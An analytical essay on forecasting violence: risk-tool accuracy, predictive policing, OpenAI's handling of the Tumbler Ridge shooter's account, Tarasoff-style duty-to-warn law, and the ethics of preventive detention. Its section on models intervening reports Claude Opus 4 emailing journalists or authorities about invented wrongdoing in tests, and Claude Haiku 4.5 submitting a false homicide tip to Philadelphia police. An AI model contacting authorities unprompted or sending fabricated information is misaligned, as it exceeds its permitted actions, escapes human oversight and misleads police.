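Psychiatrists now often use structured tools, which add up facts such as a person's age, past offences and drug use. Researchers usually measure these tools by the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen violent person a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violent person. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. *Psychiatric risk assessment methods* (2005), a review by Sweden's health technology agency, SBU, concluded that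 even the best-documented tools misclassified between a quarter and a third of patients.

The tools predict violence better than unaided judgement does. SBU's *Bilaga 2 Inkluderade systematiska översikter* (2025), a table of later reviews, includes a comparison across 31 studies in which structured tools had an AUC of about 0.70 for violence and unstructured clinical judgement had 0.62. In another review in the table, the two instruments that SBU had singled out in 2005 each had an AUC of 0.69. The tools are a real improvement on the psychiatrists in Steadman's courtrooms, but they still cannot reliably predict what a particular patient will do.

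An AUC leaves out the base rate, so it does not show how many of the people flagged would be violent. In a meta-analysis by the psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues, summarised in *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, a median of around 41% of the people flagged by risk assessment tools went on to be violent. More than 90% of those rated low-risk did not. The tools were therefore better at identifying people who could safely be released than people who needed to be held. The 41% figure depended on violence being fairly common in the groups studied, which were mostly people who had already offended.

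Machine learning has so far made little difference to how well violence can be predicted. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 models from 38 studies. The most common AUC range was 0.70 to 0.80. Five models scored above 0.90, but such scores should be treated with caution because half of the 40 models had fewer than ten violent outcomes for each variable the researchers entered. A model trained on so few outcomes tends to fit quirks of its own data, and only three studies tested a model on people from another place or period. Only eight reported calibration, which matters most for a figure like Martin's 95%.

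If a tool of this quality (an AUC of 0.75) were used to predict homicide, and its scores followed the usual bell curves, setting it to catch half of future killers would also flag about 17% of everyone else. If 1 in 10,000 people went on to kill, the tool would wrongly flag about 3,400 people for every future killer it caught.

Researchers have also found it hard to predict suicide, which is also rare and depends on one person's decision. Matthew Spittal and colleagues analysed 53 studies that used machine learning to predict suicide and found the predictions too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding whom to help first, according to Scimex's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025).

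These results do not show how well a leading AI model of late 2026 would predict harm if it could read years of a person's messages. Most of the models that Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed were random forests, boosted decision trees or neural networks trained for a single task. One used BERT, an early language model from Google.

### Scoring people for the police

The tools above mostly assess patients, prisoners and people already before a court. Police forces have tried the more ambitious task of ranking people in the general population.

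In 2013, Chicago's police began using the Strategic Subject List, in which an algorithm ranked people by how likely they were to be involved in a shooting or a killing. At first the algorithm relied on arrest records, giving high scores to people whom police had arrested alongside murder victims or the victims' associates. In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation compared the 426 people on the first list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were just as likely to become victims of a shooting or murder. Of the 405 people murdered in the city over the following year, three were on the list. People on the list were also more likely to be arrested for a shooting, and the researchers suspected that officers were using the list to look for suspects.

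The city later scored nearly 400,000 people, then dropped the program in 2019. Los Angeles ended a similar one, Operation LASER, after its inspector general found no strong evidence that it reduced crime. At a National Academies workshop, the sociologist Sarah Brayne said that it is largely unknown how well such programs work, because police have applied them unsystematically and collected too little data.

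British police have kept more figures, and some show poor accuracy. For *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess (2026) obtained performance data for 13 models that Avon and Somerset Police built to score people in and around Bristol. They gave the data to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. One model was meant to predict burglars. For more than three years, fewer than 1 in 10 of the people it marked as high-risk went on to offend. The force replied that it had never used that model, and that an automated process had kept auditing an old file.

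The force's main offender model is more accurate about the people it flags. About three-quarters of them do offend, probably because the model scores people with a recent link to an offence and counts common crimes as well as rare ones. But it flags only a third of those who offend.

Two other models were supposed to find children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. Social workers in Bristol stopped trusting them after the police removed the city council's data and used only police data. One social worker wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were getting lower risk scores than burglars. When outside reviewers tried to test the models in 2023, nobody could find the source code.

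Britain's Ministry of Justice has also tried to predict murder. Its Homicide Prediction Project began in January 2023 with data from Greater Manchester Police on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The campaign group Statewatch obtained documents in which officials expected information about mental health, addiction and self-harm to have "significant predictive power", as it reports in *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*. Statewatch says the shared data covered victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. Officials say they used only data on people with at least one conviction, according to GB News' *Labour working on 'dystopian murder prediction tool' to identify killers*. The documents Statewatch describes mention putting the system into operation one day, but give no figure for how often its predictions are right.

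The Ministry of Justice already uses a system called OASys to predict reoffending, which the government planned to replace in 2026. Staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week, according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. The ministry's research found that OASys ranked Black offenders less accurately than white offenders. A single accuracy figure for a whole population can therefore hide lower accuracy for some groups.

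Ferris and Lyall (2025), in *New Technology, Old Injustice*, describe similar systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, most of which use ordinary statistics rather than AI. They want governments to prohibit these systems. Their evidence is more about the biased data police enter and the secrecy around the results than about measured error rates, which are scarce partly because of that secrecy.

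### Records of crime and records of policing

An algorithm can learn only from recorded crimes. Victims do not report many offences, and officers find others only where they look. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, a 2026 study using Chicago data, states that "recorded crimes are not occurred crimes". According to Ferris and Lyall, police in France are 20 times more likely to stop young men they perceive as Black or Arab than to stop other people. If two men both carry knives, the one officers stop more often is more likely to have a record for it.

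Acting on a score then changes the records. Suppose two men each commit ten minor offences a year and the police normally notice one in ten, so each man gets one new entry on his record. Then an algorithm puts one of them on a watch list, and officers notice three in ten of his offences. The next year he gets three new entries and the other man gets one, so the algorithm raises his score again, even though both men have behaved the same. Brayne found this sort of loop in Los Angeles, where people gained a point for every contact with the police and officers were supposed to seek out those with many points.

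Danielle Ensign and colleagues, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), modelled feedback loops in predictions of where crime will occur. In their model, police who keep returning to wherever they last found crime can end up sending nearly every patrol to one of two neighbourhoods, although crime is almost equally common in both. The loop stops if the algorithm gives less weight to crimes that officers discovered because it had sent them there.

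Homicide is recorded fairly well, and better than drug possession, because people usually notice a killing whether or not an officer is nearby. But killings are so rare that a model has to rely on other data, such as arrests, which still reflect where police have looked.

### How can anyone check a prevented harm?

If the police detain Martin for a month and Claire comes to no harm, nobody can tell whether he was a false positive. The opposite mistake, releasing someone who goes on to kill, is obvious. Steadman describes how an Albany newspaper attacked the state's psychiatrists after police arrested two former patients for killings. Newspapers can't report on the detained patients who would have been harmless if released, because nobody can identify them. Officials therefore hear far more about mistaken releases than about mistaken detentions, which gives them a reason to detain too many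 people.

The missing outcomes also bias an algorithm's predictions. For example, judges might release armed robbers only when something not in the file, such as a supportive family in court, suggests that they have changed. If those few robbers behave well after release, an algorithm trained on their records will wrongly predict that armed robbers in general are safe.

Mistakes and disagreements within the system sometimes lead to the release of people who would otherwise have been detained, so predictions about them can be tested. At a centre in Bridgewater, Massachusetts, the psychiatrist Harry Kozol and his colleagues advised against releasing 49 patients whom courts released anyway. About 35% of them committed another serious violent offence, compared with 8% of the patients whom the team had thought safe. That suggests some skill, although Steadman objected that the team had not properly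 accounted for how long each group was free to offend. Even on these figures, nearly two-thirds of the 49 were false positives.

Comparing lenient and strict judges allows a more systematic check. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 108 offend before trial. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 80 offend. Because random assignment makes the two groups similar, the 100 extra releases account for the 28 extra offenders, so about 28% of the defendants on whom the judges disagree would offend if released. This works only if the judges rank defendants in roughly the same order and differ mainly in how many they release.

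In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates. Missing a court date is much more common than killing someone, so the algorithm had many examples to learn from.

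Where no natural experiment exists, officials can test forecasts by randomizing some decisions. A court that normally detains people whose predicted risk is above 30% could instead vary the threshold at random between 25% and 35%. Some people in that range would then go free by chance, and their behaviour would show whether the forecasts were right. Geoffrey Barnes and colleagues did something similar with about 1,500 low-risk people on probation or parole in Philadelphia, assigning some at random to lighter supervision. In results published in 2010, those people offended no more than the others.

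Suppose a system forecasts that a man, Martin, has a 95% chance of killing someone. No decent government could test that forecast by releasing a hundred men like him, because about 95 people would die if the forecast is right. Researchers can test the system on people at lower risk, or on less serious harms, but a system that is well calibrated at 10% may not be at 95%.

Sealed forecasts test predictions without interfering with anyone. The forecaster records its predictions, nobody acts on them, and researchers open them a year later to compare them with what happened. This is probably the cleanest test available for minor offences. To test predictions of killings this way, somebody would have to build a system that might correctly predict a particular person's death, and make sure that it warned no one.

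Researchers can test predictions on past killings, so that nobody dies because of the test. They give the forecaster only the information that existed on, say, 1 March 2019, and ask it who killed someone that month. It is hard to keep later information out. A large AI model may have read about the murders during training, and even a police file can reveal the answer if officers updated it after the arrest. People also intervened at the time, so some apparent false positives may be men who would have killed someone if a friend had not talked them out of it.

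Rare harms also provide few cases for checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. If 90 out of 100 forecasts made at 95% probability came true, a statistician would begin to suspect that the forecaster was overconfident, but could not be certain. Partners and former partners kill fewer than a hundred women a year in England and Wales. Even a forecaster that identified all of these killers in advance would need more than a year to show that its 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time rather than 90%.

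A machine that controlled Claire's front door could learn more, because it could wait. If Martin arrived with a knife and found the door locked, his arrival would confirm much of the forecast without Claire being hurt. Detaining him weeks earlier would have prevented anyone from getting that evidence.

### What greater intelligence can fix

AI systems are already very good at forecasting public events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots finished the summer of 2026 in a statistical tie with ten professional forecasters, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. This skill may not carry over to predicting what Martin will do, because far less is published about him than about the public events that newspapers, governments and companies cover.

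Forecasters lack some information because nobody has collected it. In the Fragile Families Challenge (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how much large surveys can make up for this. They gave 160 research teams thousands of facts from interviews about American families, covering a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict outcomes for the child and family at age 15. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and only about a twentieth in outcomes such as eviction. They did little better than a formula with four variables.

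Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) then interviewed 40 of the families to find out why outcomes were hard to predict. Some of the unpredictability came from things the survey had not asked about or had measured badly, which a superintelligence with better access could reduce. Some also came from events that had not yet happened when the survey ended, which no amount of access would have revealed.

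Richer data about a person helps with prediction. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model's answers matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. People do not always give the same answers after two weeks, so even this benchmark falls short of perfect agreement. Answering a survey is also an ordinary act that everyone in the study performed, whereas almost nobody in a sample of a thousand will ever kill.

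Other uncertainty comes from circumstances that small causes can change greatly. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that this limits even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten days. They point out that weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. They also show that individual neurons can behave chaotically, but accept that nobody knows how unpredictable this makes a person's behaviour.

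The effect of chaos on the forecast depends on how Martin would come to kill Claire. If he had a settled plan, small accidents would hardly affect the forecast. If a late bus made him miss her on Friday, he might try again on Saturday. But if he would kill her only if he was drunk and met her by chance on the one evening she was with someone else, the forecast would depend on buses, bars and other people's plans. A superintelligence might know exactly how dangerous that meeting would be but not whether it would happen.

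One reader replied to Heninger and Johnson that an intelligent agent does not need to predict a chaotic system if it can steer it, just as a skilled pinball player keeps the ball where it is easy to control. Similarly, a machine that could not foresee the meeting might still prevent it by delaying Martin's bus. This is a good answer to the worry that chaos would make a superintelligence powerless, but it does not make the forecast about Martin more accurate. If an accurate forecast is what justifies interfering with him, being able to delay his bus does not justify it.

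That leaves decisions that Martin has not made. A decision can be predictable before anyone makes it. People who know a generous friend well can often tell that she will lend them money, because they know her character and the situation she will be in. For Martin to be predictable in the same way, his temperament would have to lead him to kill in nearly every way the coming month could go. If instead he will one day weigh up whether to kill, and a phone call from his brother could sway him either way, a well-calibrated forecaster should give a middling probability until the call. More intelligence would not help, because the event that settles the matter has not happened. Telling Martin the forecast would be another event that could sway him.

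A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to predict killings far in advance. If it gave every man the base rate, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless to Claire. A far better forecaster might give most future killers a 1% chance of killing a month beforehand, 20% once they had bought a weapon, and 95% only when they were on their way. Even a superintelligence would rarely give a man 95% before the idea had occurred to him, as in Martin's case.

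## What do AI companies do when a user seems likely to harm someone?

Companies that run chatbots already make rough predictions of harm. Their software scans conversations for signs that a user may hurt someone, employees read some of the flagged conversations, and the companies report a few cases to the police. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a police officer, so a company may have better evidence than any police database. But the company also has to distinguish real plans from fiction, jokes and passing distress.

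### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence. Employees reviewed the conversations and closed the account. They considered telling the police but decided not to. O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the company required at the time to refer a user to the police (O'Leary, 2026).

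Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reported 27 wounded.

The victims' lawyers allege that in June 2025 OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called that account false (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has tested either account. If the lawyers are right, the investigators predicted the danger correctly but the wrong people made the decision, whereas Kwon's account would mean that trained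 reviewers applied the company's threshold in good faith and her case did not meet it.

Nobody knows whether a call to police would have saved anyone. The RCMP said after the shooting that officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. About two years earlier, they had seized guns there, then returned them after the lawful owner asked. Police already had a good deal of information, and a report from OpenAI eight months before she acted would have added evidence of what she was thinking about.

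### The rules for calling the police

OpenAI publicly described its rule in August 2025, two months after closing the account. Under the rule, the company "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

OpenAI's rule now requires less evidence and is firmer about what happens once that evidence is found. In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its criteria "several months" earlier, with help from mental health and law enforcement experts. The revision therefore seems to have come before the shooting, while the closed account was still in OpenAI's records. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. Her letter does not mention any review of accounts closed under the old criteria.

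OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure as of April. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context and decides whether to dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, which includes rating the risk against structured criteria. When conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

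Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after OpenAI flagged her in June 2025, so the attack was not imminent at that point in the ordinary sense of the word. If the company would refer the same account today, it must be using "imminent" to mean something closer to "possible at any time".

Other companies' published rules are vaguer. Google's policy on government requests allows it to give information to the authorities when it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and lists school shootings as an example. Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosure when the company judges it necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Meta's rules for its social networks provide for working with the police when there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. These rules give the companies wide discretion and would be difficult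 to break.

American law gives AI companies the same discretion. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose the contents of messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it, but does not require it to. Providers must, however, report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse. OpenAI made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025. Its April statement on violence gives no figures for flags, closed accounts or referrals.

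### Why one missed case cannot set the threshold

The shooting alone cannot establish that OpenAI should have called the police, though this seemed obvious to many people afterward and may be right. Judging the decision also requires knowing how many other accounts looked like the shooter's to the reviewers but belonged to people who hurt nobody, and that figure is missing.

The public facts about Tumbler Ridge don't show whether OpenAI closed 20 accounts with the same warning signs in a year or 20,000. If it closed 20 and one of the owners went on to kill, a rule of reporting every such account to the police would send officers to 19 harmless people to reach one killer, which most people would accept. If it closed 20,000, the same rule would send officers to 19,999 harmless people, many of them teenagers writing violent fiction, and police who received so many reports would probably stop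 reading them carefully.

The closest published figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users, so that was more than a million people a week, almost none of whom killed themselves that week. Conversations about shooting people are presumably much rarer, but if even one in a million users had one each week, that would be 800 accounts a week.

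Like officials who release prisoners, an AI company hears mainly about the people it let go who later hurt someone, but researchers could look for those who did not. They could take a sample of the accounts that OpenAI closed for violent content in 2024 without telling the police, match the owners against later arrest records, and count how many hurt someone. They could do this separately for each level of warning sign, since the threshold for telling the police has to fall between two levels. The study would subject users to the same intrusion they avoided when the company didn't report them, though strict confidentiality would make it much less serious than a visit from the police. Even a perfect count would not settle how many needless police visits are worth one chance to prevent a killing.

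### Tarasoff and the lawsuits

By late September 2026, victims, families and the province had brought 38 cases in the federal court for northern California over the shooting, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The province's complaint begins from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a California case about a psychotherapist.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months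 later Poddar killed her.

The California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates a duty to the person in danger. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the potential victim, telling the police or doing something else.

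The defendants objected that therapists predict violence badly. The majority replied that these therapists had predicted it correctly and were accused of failing to act on their prediction. It added that the chance of saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. Justice William Clark, dissenting, thought patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them, and dangerous people would go untreated as a result.

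Some evidence supports Clark's view. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states as they adopted different versions of the rule, and estimated that making warnings mandatory raised homicides by about 5%. This is one study of a rare outcome, and states that changed their laws may have differed in other ways, but it gives some reason to doubt that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

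Chatbot users may also leave a service that intervenes. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's court filings, Van Rootselaar complained in late 2025 about ChatGPT's more cautious replies and said she would use other AI tools, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. A user who fears a referral can also run an open-weight model on a home computer, where no company reads the conversations.

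Part of *Tarasoff* applies fairly well to OpenAI. OpenAI's employees had read the conversations and discussed the danger, and calling the police would have taken a few minutes. Like Tarasoff's parents, the province alleges that the defendants recognised the danger and failed to act. That claim would let a court avoid asking how well anyone can predict a shooting, so the dispute over what the investigators recommended matters a great deal.

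The analogy with therapists is weaker when it comes to the relationship with the person. A therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge what patients mean, and has perhaps a few dozen patients. OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger that software picked out of many millions of conversations. In a filing that became public in December 2026, the company denied having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports. It also pointed out that ChatGPT had refused requests from the user in the case more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support OpenAI's defence against the charge that ChatGPT helped her, but they may also help the plaintiffs argue that the company should have warned someone, because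 they show how often its own software found something wrong.

The lack of an identifiable victim is probably a bigger obstacle. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had told the authorities that he would kill some child in his neighbourhood if released. They released him without warning anyone, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The same California court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child. No public information shows that Van Rootselaar named her victims to ChatGPT in June 2025.

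Claire, by contrast, is the sort of person *Tarasoff* protects. Under the 1976 rule, a therapist who concluded that Martin was likely to kill her would have to protect her even if he had threatened nobody, because the duty depended on the therapist's judgement of the danger. California's legislature narrowed the rule in 1985. A therapist there is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Martin has made no threat, so the forecast alone would create no liability.

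The province has other arguments in case the one based on *Tarasoff* fails. One is that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and reporting threats and then did it carelessly. If that argument succeeds, a company with a detailed referral policy will be easier to sue than one without, and lawyers will advise AI companies to promise less.

### Canada's proposed rules

Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. The company agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to get better at finding banned users who return. British Columbia also asked for "clear reporting thresholds" that would apply to every AI company in the country, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

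Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. As published by Parliament, the bill would create a commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. The harm need not be imminent, and in Canadian law reasonable suspicion requires less than a belief that something is more likely than not. The company would only need to suspect a risk, and the bill doesn't say how large that risk must be. If a 1% chance of a killing counts, content from a great many angry people would meet the threshold.

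But the guidelines would be advice, not requirements, and the bill expressly does not require companies to search for harmful content. A company that searched less would find less to report. According to *Bill C-34*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, companies would have to publish their procedures for alerting the police and figures on how often they do so. Those figures would not show how many similar accounts a company decided not to refer.

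Civil liberties groups fear that companies will report too much. An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions predicts that vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. In early December 2026 the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, so Canada had not yet placed any new legal duty to warn on AI companies. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reported that the government might change the bill.

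### May the model itself step in?

In these cases, people at the company decide whether to call the police. An AI model with access to email or a web browser could contact the police without them. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models, in different terms, to refuse to help with violence and to leave preventing it mostly to others.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that describes how the company wants its model to behave, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife to a user who asks, but refuse if he says he wants to kill his sister with it. Claude may also address his stated intent, and may stay wary even if he then claims to be joking. When someone's life is at risk, it should point the user to emergency services. Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for harm it would itself cause, and to be much more reluctant to intervene uninvited against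 harm by others. Even the absolute prohibitions restrict only Claude's own actions. It must never help build a biological weapon, but it has no duty to do whatever would stop someone else from building one. One advantage is that Claude can always satisfy every prohibition by refusing, whereas a duty to prevent every attack could require almost anything, including spying on users.

Anthropic accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report serious wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, once other options have run out. For now, it asks Claude to more or less rule this out, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great damage, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from AIs.

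OpenAI's Model Spec plays a similar role for its models. Earlier editions barred them from acting as enforcers of law or morality, and allowed them to try to avert imminent harm only through what they wrote to the user. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and harm minimization as one of the others. Under the new version, models should use more judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, but within firm boundaries and under human oversight. Secretly reporting a user to the police would be hard to reconcile with those priorities, although faithfulness and harm minimization conflict directly when a user says they are going to kill someone.

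These rules do less to prevent intervention than they might appear to, since a company's reviewers can call the police even if the model does not. The main reasons for the rules are also weaknesses of present models. Claude usually sees one conversation, cannot check what it reads, and may be talking to someone who has invented a crime to provoke a reaction. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities about wrongdoing that the testers had made up. A forecaster that knew Martin's whole history and was right 95% of the time would not have these weaknesses, and few of Anthropic's stated reasons would count against letting it call the police.

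An AI model can easily send the police false information, as the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 did in July 2026. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of them was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders that had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page contained no description of a killer. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

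Claude was not trying to protect anyone, and the murder had already happened, so the incident is weak evidence about how a model would behave if it believed a user was about to kill someone. It is better evidence about oversight. Anthropic disclosed the tip in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and the police learned of it only when the company contacted them that week, nearly twelve weeks after Claude sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. A false tip should be filtered out, but if AI systems began sending tips in large numbers, police forces would filter them more aggressively, and they could miss a true warning about someone like Van Rootselaar.

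## Does acting on a prediction deny respect to a person who could still choose otherwise?

Most complaints about prediction are about its mistakes. Risk tools flag people who would never have hurt anyone, and they are trained on skewed police records. The forecaster in Martin's case makes few mistakes, but many philosophers and lawyers would still object to locking Martin up, because he could decide not to kill Claire and nobody has let him make that decision.

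### The argument from respect

The objection has three premises:

1. Martin is a responsible agent. He can understand why he must not kill Claire and act on that understanding, so he is able to refrain.
2. Respecting a responsible agent means leaving him to decide whether to obey the law, and using force only once he starts to break it.
3. Detaining Martin because of a forecast takes that decision away before he has made it.

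If all three are true, detaining him is disrespectful however good the forecast is.

A 95% forecast is compatible with the first premise because it concerns what Martin will do, not what he is able to do. People can be sure that an honest colleague won't steal the petty cash while knowing that she easily could. A 100% forecast would raise a further problem, discussed in the debate about prepunishment and determinism. The third premise is also hard to deny if Martin is in a cell, so most of the argument is about the second premise.

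The legal philosopher Antony Duff defends a version of this view in an essay on pretrial detention, which Walen discusses at length in his review of the Oxford essays. Duff thinks the presumption of innocence has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it stops a court from punishing a defendant until the prosecution has proved the case. In the broad sense, it is a form of trust that citizens owe one another, and the state may withdraw it only after proving that someone has committed a crime. Duff accepts that this trust is risky. Members of a liberal democracy, he writes, "must be willing to accept some kinds of risk", including the risk that others will commit crimes against them.

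On Duff's view, a court may still require a defendant to turn up for trial, and may detain one who tries to flee or interfere with the case. The police may also use force against someone who has embarked on a crime, so they could stop Martin once he had set out to kill Claire.

This argument is most persuasive when the risks are small and widely shared. Everyone in a city runs a slight risk of being attacked by a stranger, and in return nobody goes to jail on suspicion. Claire gets the same freedom as everyone else but faces a 95% chance of being killed. Duff wrote "some kinds of risk", so he could say that hers is too great. He could also say that the state should guard Claire and leave Martin alone, though she might then have to spend a month in hiding.

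Duff also thinks people whose trustworthiness is in doubt can owe others some reassurance. Mayson (2018), in *Dangerous Defendants*, asks whether this duty could justify detaining dangerous defendants before trial, a conclusion Duff rejects. Her answer depends on where the duty comes from. Martin may owe Claire something now, such as a promise to keep away from her street, if being a risk is enough to create the duty, but he owes her nothing yet if only a blameworthy choice creates it.

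### What a conviction changes

Walen largely agrees with Duff. He argues that because the state holds Martin responsible for his choices, it owes him the presumption that he will choose rightly, and detaining him on the opposite presumption is disrespectful. Tadros, another contributor to the Oxford essays, had taken Walen to mean that people who presume Martin will do wrong are treating him as though he had no free will. An official could avoid that metaphysical mistake by saying, "I know he could refrain, but I don't think he will." Walen replies that his point is moral, and that the detention is disrespectful even if the official has no false beliefs about free will.

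In *A punitive precondition for preventive detention* (2011), Walen argues that someone convicted of a very serious crime, or a string of serious crimes, no longer deserves to be presumed law-abiding for some period afterwards. Losing the presumption is part of the punishment. Suppose a court sends a man to prison for ten years and removes the presumption for fifteen. If he is still dangerous when the prison term ends, the state may detain him for up to five more years, a fixed limit that the English IPP sentence lacks.

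Walen makes an exception for emergencies, allowing the state to use force because of a prediction if the harm is imminent and there is no alternative. But if the police can watch a dangerous man and are likely to catch him committing a preparatory crime or an attempt before he hurts anyone, they must watch him instead of detaining him. In other work from 2011, Walen thought the state could justify detention of less than six months by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. On that view the state might be allowed to hold Martin for a month, but on the stricter view in the review it could not, at least while the police were able to watch him.

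Morse (2011), in *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, defends current law's division between detention for crime and detention for mental illness, which he calls "desert/disease jurisprudence". He opposes expanding either category and regards commitments like that of Leroy Hendricks as plainly punishment under another name. On this view, Martin must stay free because he is neither guilty nor ill. Morse admits that his limits have "a cost to public safety", and in this case Claire would very probably die.

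Legislatures may also be tempted to get round strict limits. In *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, Ferzan points out that states unable to restrain dangerous but responsible people have expanded the criminal law to cover very early steps towards a crime, even though those steps deserve little or no punishment. She proposes allowing restraint without a conviction, but only after the person has taken a blameworthy step towards the harm.

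Others express the same protection as a presumption of harmlessness. In *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981), Jean Floud and Warren Young argued that people are entitled to be treated as free of harmful intentions, and that those who have already done grave harm can lose this entitlement. Ashworth and Zedner similarly argue in *Preventive Justice* that preventive detention should be allowed only for someone who has forfeited the presumption by committing a serious violent crime and is still dangerous.

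Strong enough evidence of guilt defeats the presumption of innocence, but the presumption of harmlessness has to work differently. If strong enough evidence of danger defeated it, a 95% forecast would surely be enough, and Martin would have no protection. So Martin has to be entitled to the presumption until he does something to lose it, whatever the evidence about his future.

That doesn't explain why anyone has such an entitlement. Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, complains that writers use the presumption of innocence to mean so many things that it is often "rhetorical window dressing" for other assumptions. The presumption of harmlessness may be open to the same complaint. The best explanation available is probably Walen's, that a state which will hold people to account owes them some trust first.

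Forfeiture also has the awkward consequence that the state could treat two equally dangerous people differently. Suppose Claire has another former partner, Owen, who once went to prison for stabbing someone, and the forecaster gives him, like Martin, a 95% chance of killing her. Ashworth and Zedner could let the state detain Owen but not Martin. Owen's record can't justify this as evidence of danger, because the forecaster has already taken it into account. Mayson likewise argues that a criminal charge gives no reason to treat two equally dangerous people differently unless it has some moral significance.

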